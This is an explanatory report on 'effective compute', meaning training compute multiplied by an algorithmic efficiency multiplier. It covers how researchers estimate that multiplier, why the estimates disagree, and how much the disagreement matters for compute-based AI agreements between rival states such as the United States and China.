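# Effective compute as a measure of rival states' AI capacity

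## What is effective compute, and why would rival states want to measure it?

Effective compute measures the resources behind an artificial intelligence (AI) system by multiplying the number of arithmetic operations used to train it by a factor for how efficiently the training method used them. Researchers introduced the measure to describe progress across the whole field as both computers and methods improved. It has since drawn interest as a possible basis for agreements between rival states, above all the United States and China, to limit each other's AI development. A state with fewer chips may keep up by using each one more efficiently, and counting chips alone would not reveal this.

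### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets their values. The developer feeds the model text, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. A training run is this process from start to finish, and for the largest models it takes thousands of chips weeks or months.

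The compute of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed.

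For a language model, two facts about the run are enough for a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in roughly two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, such as the computation that grows with the length of the passage the model is reading. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active parameters.

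Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand A100s running at full rated speed would finish in a little over three weeks, but they would take longer in practice because real chips fall short of that speed.

### What the operations buy

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The standard measure of its progress is the pretraining loss, the model's average error on text that the developer held back from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of about 2.1, while one that always gave it a one-in-four chance would have a loss of about 1.4.

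Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, a regularity called a scaling law. In their fit, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided the developer split the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by a little over 3 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

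The curve cannot fall to zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and so a common form of the law includes a floor:

L = L₀ + A / C^α

L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. Because the constants differ between experimental settings, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Within the range where the law holds, one can use it to estimate how much compute a particular method would have needed to reach a given loss. Measuring effective compute depends on being able to make this estimate.

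### The efficiency multiplier

Two developers can spend the same compute and end up with different losses, because one has a better model design, cleaner data or a better training procedure. Each method has its own curve. Suppose an older method needs 50 units of compute to reach a loss that a newer one reaches with 10. The newer method then has an efficiency multiplier of 5, and the older one is the reference algorithm, the fixed method that serves as the baseline. Effective compute follows directly:

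E = C × m

C is the compute actually spent and m is the multiplier. A run of 10 units with the newer method has an effective compute of 50, because the reference algorithm would have needed 50 units to do as well. The same run would have a different effective compute if it were measured against a different reference algorithm. The multiplier has several names. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calls it the "algorithmic multiplier", and the research institute Epoch AI uses the term "compute efficiency gains" in *AI software progress*.

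*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also splits the multiplier into two parts, treating better methods as if they enlarged the model and the dataset. A method that makes each parameter and each token as useful as two quadruples effective compute, because compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens.

The idea goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI paper about image recognition. To isolate the contribution of better methods, Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed and compared the compute needed to reach it. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 system that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. This meant that the right label had to be among a system's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of images. They counted the operations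 that newer designs needed to reach this target, mostly by re-running public versions. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as many operations on each pass.

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while efficiency on the AlexNet task improved 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They were estimating how much more compute it would take to reach 2018 results by scaling up 2012 methods, with more parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

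The paper describes this part as more speculative than the rest, with good reason. The 25-fold gain came from one task, and on machine translation the paper found a 61-fold gain in only three years. Even the 44-fold gain depended on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

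In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) turned the comparison into a general method, which they named the compute-equivalent gain. They test a model trained with compute C, then add an improvement and test it again. They then estimate the larger amount of compute, C′, that would have produced that second score without the improvement. The gain is C′ divided by C. They applied this to techniques that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and most had gains above 5 on the relevant tests. But they warned that a gain of 5 on one test is not equivalent to five times the compute overall, because more compute tends to help with nearly everything, whereas learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic.

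A multiplier may also change with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines it as a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches its performance with C / f(C). If f varies with compute, the gain is scale-dependent and a single number can't describe it, so a multiplier measured on small models may be wrong for the large ones that governments care about.

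### One run, or a whole country's chips

The compute discussed so far is that of a single run. A state also has a total capacity, which depends on the hardware inside its borders or under its control. Its effective capacity over a year is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each, the number of seconds in a year, the share of that time the chips are in use, and the multiplier.

A state with one million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second and busy 40 percent of the time, would carry out about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year before any multiplier. That is enough for about two thousand runs of the size worked out above. No state would use all its capacity for such runs, because the chips also have to serve customers and run experiments. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause agreed between two AI powers and divides installed compute among customers, research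 into stronger models and research into safety. Gan assumes that at full speed, half goes to research into stronger models and 5 percent to safety. Two states with equal capacity could divide it quite differently.

An agreement could limit either the operations used in a run or the computing capacity a state holds. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on total operations from caps on hardware, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, make the same distinction between thresholds in FLOP and thresholds in FLOP per second. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, sets limits on training in FLOP. A parity ratio, such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1, limits capacity because it applies to the proportion between two states' holdings.

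A cap on the size of individual runs still lets a state do as many permitted runs as its chips allow, while a limit on the ratio of capacity between states still lets a state put most of its chips into one enormous run. The two limits also need different multipliers. The multiplier for a run should reflect the efficiency of the method used in that run, while the multiplier for a country should reflect some average over all its laboratories, the best of which may be well ahead of the rest.

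### Why rivals would want such a measure

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips are physical goods that outsiders can identify, count and track, while almost every other input to AI, especially skilled people, is much harder to quantify. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

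Counting chips is still difficult. To compare different models, analysts convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Peak speed can overstate a chip's real performance, however, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cautions that the rated speed of chips from the Chinese company Huawei may not match how they perform in practice. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. If the rest of that estimate is right, China's total is between about 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which is a wide range for an arms inspector but a difference of less than a factor of two.

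A count of chips leaves out the quality of the methods that run on them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much compute as China. Whether its lead in AI is that large depends on how well each side uses its compute, and even with equal compute, the two would be unequal if one had better algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used tonnage to limit the battleships of five powers. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues against any binding agreement, holds that "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It objects that counting a model's parameters reveals little about capability, which is fair, but compute is a better candidate than parameters. Effective compute tries to improve the measure further by adjusting the amount of compute for the quality of the algorithms.

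Heim and Koessler considered effective compute for domestic regulation and advised against it. Developers had not agreed on which performance test should define it, nobody could know its value for certain until a training run ended, and checking it might expose trade secrets. They thought it better suited to companies' internal use, though they allowed that a standardized version might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. The secrecy problem can only be worse between rival states. But leaving out the multiplier does not avoid the difficulty, because a treaty based on raw compute in effect assigns every party a multiplier of 1.

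Suppose State A has 10 units of compute and a multiplier of 1, while State B has 4 units and a multiplier of 2.5. Both multipliers are measured against the same reference algorithm, so each state has an effective compute of 10. By this measure they are equal, even though A has two and a half times as much hardware, and they might agree to freeze their holdings at current levels.

Suppose the estimate of B's multiplier was wrong. If the true figure is 1.25, B has an effective compute of 5, half of A's. If it is 5, B has 20, twice as much as A, and to restore parity A would have to double its hardware or B would have to give up half of its hardware. Any error in the multiplier changes the result by the same factor. An error of a factor of two is plausible, since published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

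With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, halving effective compute raises loss by about 3.5 percent. There is no fixed rate for converting a difference in loss into a difference in what a model can do, so half the effective compute does not mean models that are half as good. The example compares only inputs. Even so, inspectors who counted every chip correctly could not tell the three cases apart, because they would find 10 units in A and 4 in B in every case.

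## How are efficiency multipliers estimated?

That example assumed a multiplier for State B. In practice, nobody can measure a multiplier directly from a chip or a finished model. Researchers infer it by comparing models' capabilities to the compute that went into them, and they have five main ways to do this.

Nearly all published figures are yearly rates. A rate of 3× a year means the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. The multiplier is this rate compounded from the date of the reference algorithm, so at 3× a year the newest methods would have a multiplier of 9 against a reference algorithm two years old. The rates describe the whole field or its leading models, and none of the five methods yields a separate figure for the United States or China.

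### Retraining to a fixed score

The oldest and most direct method is the one Hernandez and Brown used for their AlexNet comparison. They calculated the training compute each newer design needed to match AlexNet by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in a pass through the data, and the number of passes. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and the later MobileNet needed 11 times less. The 44-fold gain they found by 2019 is equivalent to efficiency doubling every 16 months, or growing about 1.7× a year.

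"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" counts operations rather than money because dollar costs also reflect better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware, none of which belongs in an efficiency multiplier. It found that the number of operations needed to train a model to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 design, fell 10-fold. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60.

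Even a measurement this direct depends on the experimenter's choices. A training program usually makes smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on. Under the standard schedule, many of the newer designs reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the schedule cut the size of the adjustments tenfold. Hernandez and Brown switched to a smoother schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold but didn't meaningfully change the designs' final accuracy.

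Retraining works only at a level of performance that the old design can reach with a practical amount of compute. AlexNet met this condition easily, but a language model design from 2012 would need a prohibitive amount of compute to match models from the 2020s. Hernandez and Brown suggested using scaling laws to estimate how much compute such a run would have needed. More recent experiments, such as those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrain old language model designs on a small scale and extrapolate from the results. The 44-fold result is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns one task and a kind of model that no longer leads the field.

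### Regression on past models

In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied scaling laws to published results on language models instead of training new ones. They collected results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had all the data they needed for some 231 models from 2012 to 2023: each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data, and error in predicting either Wikipedia articles or an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank.

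They started from a scaling law that treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a steady yearly rate, so that each parameter and token counts for more as time passes. They then fitted the constants and growth rates to the losses of all the models at once. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2018 model of the same size would have done with the same data, they attribute the difference to the date, which they use as a proxy for better methods.

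The two growth rates together determine how fast effective compute grows. If parameters became twice as useful every 24 months and tokens every 12, effective compute would grow 2 × 4 = 8-fold over 24 months, doubling every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. When they pooled the ten best versions, the central estimate fell only slightly, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

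The method holds pretraining loss fixed, so it does not measure gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. It also cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. A more serious problem is that newer models tended to have both better methods and more compute, so there are few cases where one changed without the other. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

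The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls this "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He reports an argument by Parker Whitfill of MIT that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is a particular problem when measuring rival states, because a state's multiplier should capture differences between laboratories.

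### Combining benchmark scores

Governments care about what finished models can do, and loss on Wikipedia text is at best an indirect guide to that. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, measure it more directly, but most stay useful for only a year or two. Older models fail almost every question on a hard benchmark, and newer models answer almost every question on an easy one correctly. In both cases, the scores don't show which model is better.

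Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They fitted a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark so that the gap between the two would predict the model's score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Models tested on several benchmarks linked the easy ones to the hard ones. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, a capability of 2.65.

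The second step relates capability to training compute:

C_m = k log F + b

In this equation, C_m is the model's capability, not its compute. F is the training compute in FLOP, and the logarithm is natural. The constant k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If two models use the same compute, the one with the higher b is more capable because its methods are better.

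Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models that differed in compute but used the same methods and data. They found three suitable families, all made by Meta (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. They then used k to calculate b for every model whose training compute was known. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year.

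The efficiency gain follows from asking how much less compute the new methods need to reach the old capability. If b rises by 0.297, then k log F can fall by 0.297, so log F can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. The yearly gain is therefore

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6× a year.

This figure is very sensitive to k, which appears in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA family on its own gives a k of 0.18 and a gain of 5× a year (95 percent interval 2× to 10×). Llama 2 gives 0.20 and 4× (1× to 10×), and Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20× (7× to 50×). A low k means that compute adds less capability, which raises the estimate in two ways. Better methods must account for more of the observed progress, and each unit of progress is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others but found no good reason to exclude it.

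The estimate also depends on other reasonable choices. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, whatever its methods, the gain fell to 2.7× a year. That approach probably attributes to compute some of the progress that came from better methods, but it uses far more data. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the gain rose to 9× a year. They also tried a check that didn't use the equation, looking for later models that reached the same narrow band of capability with less compute. The results ranged from 2× to 400× a year depending on the band, and they considered this check quite unreliable.

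The central estimate holds a broad measure of capability fixed, so it includes at least some of the gains from post-training. It excludes models that Ho and colleagues identified as distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The compute used in a distilled model's own training run understates the total compute needed to produce it. Companies often do not disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have remained in the data. The equation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the data were too limited to test this.

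### Falling prices

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but they do publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running a whole benchmark on each model. The total cost matters because recent models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per question.

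They fitted an equation relating the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date, which shows how fast the cost of a given score fell. They then separated the effect of better methods from other reasons for lower prices. To limit the effect of profit margins, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone may download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. To remove the effect of better chips, they divided by an estimate of how fast hardware had become cheaper, roughly 30 percent a year.

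On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the cost of achieving a given score with open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Excluding hardware gains, it fell 3.2-fold a year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8). The figure for a competition mathematics benchmark was 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9). Gundlach and colleagues summarize the result as about 3× a year.

These figures exclude models that were both more expensive and worse than an earlier model. When every open-weight model is included, the gain on the mathematics benchmark falls to 1.9×, and the estimate for GPQA Diamond is 0.85×, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues defend the narrower sample by arguing that a customer who wants a given score will pick the cheapest model that achieves it, while many other models are designed for something else, such as speed. That is a fair argument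 for using the narrower sample to measure the best available methods, but the broader sample may better reflect a whole country's average efficiency.

Prices also reflect the compute used to run a model, whereas effective compute, as defined earlier, concerns the compute used to train it. A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction achieved this way takes between ten and a hundred times as much training compute. Prices can therefore fall while training compute rises, which makes this method poorly suited to an agreement that caps individual training runs. It is more relevant to a limit on total computing capacity, since a state's chips have to run models as well as train them.

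Any measure of cost at a fixed score has another limitation, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes in a 2026 review of ways to measure capability. The cost is finite only if the model can reach the score. There is some evidence that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for their predecessors at any expense, and a price series for an older, easier score won't show this improvement.

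### The length of tasks

METR is best known for measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used this trend to work out how fast efficiency had improved. They assumed that a model's horizon depends only on its effective compute. If one knows how much a given increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon, the growth of the horizon shows how fast effective compute must have grown. Subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves the growth in efficiency:

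efficiency growth = (horizon growth / γ) − compute growth

All three growth rates are natural logarithms per year, so subtracting one from another is equivalent to dividing the ordinary growth factors. The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1 percent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their estimate was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long.

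In round numbers, a doubling every seven months is a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing this by 0.454 gives 2.62, so effective compute must have grown about 14× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in actual compute for the largest training runs at about 4× a year, a rate of 1.39. Subtracting this from 2.62 leaves 1.23, or efficiency growth of about 3.4× a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used their own data on compute and got 1.27, or about 3.5×.

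The 95 percent interval runs from about 2× to 37×. It is wide partly because γ, like k in the benchmark method, is in a denominator and is estimated from very few models. The Qwen models' horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and the direct tests of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The relationship also flattened somewhat among the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, although a larger model would have made better use of more text.

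The estimate also depends heavily on the period. In METR's updated figures, which Tadepalli reports, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Using that pace in the same calculation, with γ and compute growth unchanged, would give an efficiency gain of roughly 18× a year. Efficiency may have improved that much faster, or horizons may now respond more strongly to effective compute than the two model families suggest, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its advantages are that it includes the gains from post-training and that the length of a task means more to a policymaker than a loss or an index number.

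### Estimates from 2026

The newest published figure, from October 2026, combines older ones. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, needed the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run to study whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips. He gave half the weight to the price-based estimate for GPQA Diamond and split the other half equally among the 2024 regression, a similar regression for image recognition, and the small part of the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that did not depend on the size of the training run. The result is about 2.5× a year, with a 95 percent range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

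The weights are a matter of judgement, and equal weights would have given about 2.2×. The most recent data used end in November 2025, so the paper's date is not evidence that anyone has measured 2026 models.

Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, is much higher, at around 10× a year once all training is counted, including post-training. He gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The published estimates he reviewed had error bars running from about 1.1× to 300×, and none fully captured post-training, for which there is little public data on compute. He is more confident that progress is "several times per year", because quite different approaches all support that rate. A simple comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does far better on a broad test of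 knowledge, which implies a gain of between 2× and 5× a year.

That agreement is reassuring about the order of magnitude, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The regression measures the compute needed to predict text, while the price method measures the cost of answering questions, so it may be partly a coincidence that both give about 3×. Some of the estimates also share data. For example, Llama 3.1 helps set the slope in both the benchmark method and the task-length method. Most of the estimates also assume that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) singles out this assumption as a weakness in the current data and calls for measurements at several scales.

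Forecasters still have to choose a number. *From AGI to ASI* uses a cautious 3× for efficiency and multiplies it by 1.5× for better hardware and 2.5× for higher spending, so effective compute grows by roughly 10× a year. With the 6× from the benchmark method, the same calculation would give more than 20×. Estimates of the catch-up rate, which measures how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, can be higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a central estimate of 60× a year.

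The table below converts the main estimates to yearly rates. Its ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are 80 or 90 percent intervals and others are 95 percent.

| Method | Period | Quantity measured | Central estimate per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to a fixed score (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | Compute to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | No interval given |
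| Regression on past models (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 2012–2023 | Compute to reach a given pretraining loss | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Combined benchmark scores (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | Up to 2025 | Training compute to reach a given capability score | 6× | 1× to 50× (95% intervals of three model families) |
| Falling prices (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024–November 2025 | Cost of running open-weight models at a given score, with hardware gains removed | 3× | 1.4× to 7.9× (90% intervals of two benchmarks) |
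| Length of tasks (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*) | 2019–2025 | Training compute to reach a given time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Weighted combination (Tadepalli) | 2012–2025 | Mainly the compute to run a model at a given level of performance | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× (95%) |
| Expert judgement (Epoch AI) | As of February 2026 | All training compute, including post-training, to reach a given capability | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

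## Why do the estimates disagree, and how much does it matter?

Central estimates of the efficiency gain range from under 2× to 60× a year. Small datasets explain part of the spread. The estimates also differ because researchers count different things as progress, and because most assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. The clearest evidence against that assumption comes from an attempt to reconstruct the total gain from individual improvements.

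### Taking the gain apart

The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 implies that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient by 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

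No single component made much difference. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67×, and a better way of marking the order of tokens gave 1.44×. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments over the run, gave less than 1.05×.

Researchers usually multiply the gains from individual changes together. When the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the standard design before Transformers) is included, the predicted total is 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9× when they compared the complete modern design with an LSTM. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse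 than the original Model T because the other parts don't suit the engine. Swapping out one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. An inspector who multiplied the reported gains from a rival's published techniques would overestimate the rival's multiplier for the same reason.

Three other improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other papers. They allowed about 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), up to 3× for better data, and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total to about 76×, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

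To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs of up to 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× to 29× as the loss fell. They then extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training run, and calculated a 352× gain from the move from LSTMs to early Transformers.

A change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data contributes another 3.7×. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the model and the dataset should grow in equal proportion. Everything else contributes 2.6×. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of it comes from the two changes that matter more at larger scales.

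The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and in Epoch AI's review Anson Ho objects that the dependence on scale might change with scale. The total is also very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent either way. When they made the curves match the experimental results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since researchers have put far less effort into scaling them than Transformers. An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000×, which nearly matched the 2024 trend, while the current version leaves a 6.5-fold gap.

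In the discussion below Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a critic also pointed out that the Gundlach team's experiments tested six innovations, when the field has produced more than forty. The team replied that many of those, including several used by recent Chinese models, appeared after mid-2023 and so fall outside the period they set out to explain.

### Why some gains grow with compute

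The scaling laws introduced earlier show how a multiplier can depend on scale. Suppose the loss under an old method is L₀ + A / C^α, where C is the old method's compute. Under a better method it is L₀ + B / K^β, where K is the new method's compute. The two methods perform equally well when

A / C^α = B / K^β

Solving for K gives the compute that the new method needs:

K = (B / A)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

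The multiplier is C divided by K, so

m = (A / B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the multiplier grows with C. With illustrative exponents of 0.05 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, m grows as the square root of C, so 100 times the compute makes the multiplier ten times larger.

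C is hypothetical, however, because nobody trains the old model. An inspector would count K, the compute that the new method uses. The multiplier grows as K^(β/α − 1), so with the same exponents, 100 times as much actual compute makes the multiplier 100 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents that are closer together: 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. With these, a 100-fold increase in the LSTM's compute raises the multiplier about 3.6-fold, while a 100-fold increase in the Transformer's compute raises it about sixfold.

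Evidence from larger models points the same way but is rougher. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as an older system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of just over 20×. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and roughly matched a system that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of about 50×. The two comparisons used different language pairs, and in both the older system combined several models, which takes a lot of compute to improve a score. In their own tests on small models, Sanderson and colleagues found that techniques they expected to help mainly at large scale hurt the smallest models and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

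Scale dependence also means that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress partly reflects growth in compute. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and never improved it, its advantage over the LSTM would still have grown every year as runs got bigger. Byrnes uses this example to argue that much of the trend in the 2024 regression comes from the delayed gains of one old invention. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms might have given a developer that stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP only a 20× gain, less than the 32× they attribute to better chips.

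*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which the multiplier can never exceed the amount of training compute available to use it. A state with a fixed amount of compute would then eventually stop improving, even with excellent algorithms. Nobody has shown that real algorithms behave this way, but even a weaker form of the effect would keep a cap on compute effective for longer than a constant yearly gain suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) draws this conclusion about limits on the size of training runs, but warns that the evidence concerns pretraining loss and that nobody has cleanly measured the effect for post-training.

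### The same models against different baselines

When multipliers vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute but no change in method. The models' efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. If the reference is instead a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the multiplier stays at 2× and the growth rate is zero.

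The estimate of zero growth against a dense Transformer assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a 2× advantage at every scale. Forethought cites two other estimates of that advantage, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the advantage grows with compute. If either is right, the same models would show some growth against a dense Transformer too. That rate would still differ from the one measured against an LSTM, and there is no technical reason to call either the true rate.

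The choice of reference algorithm matters even when two states use identical methods. Suppose State A's largest training run uses ten times as much compute as State B's. If the reference is the method they share, A's run has ten times the effective compute of B's. If the reference is instead an older method with the illustrative exponents above, the ratio is 100 to 1, because the older method would need 100 times as much compute to match A's model as to match B's. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the ratio is about 24 to 1.

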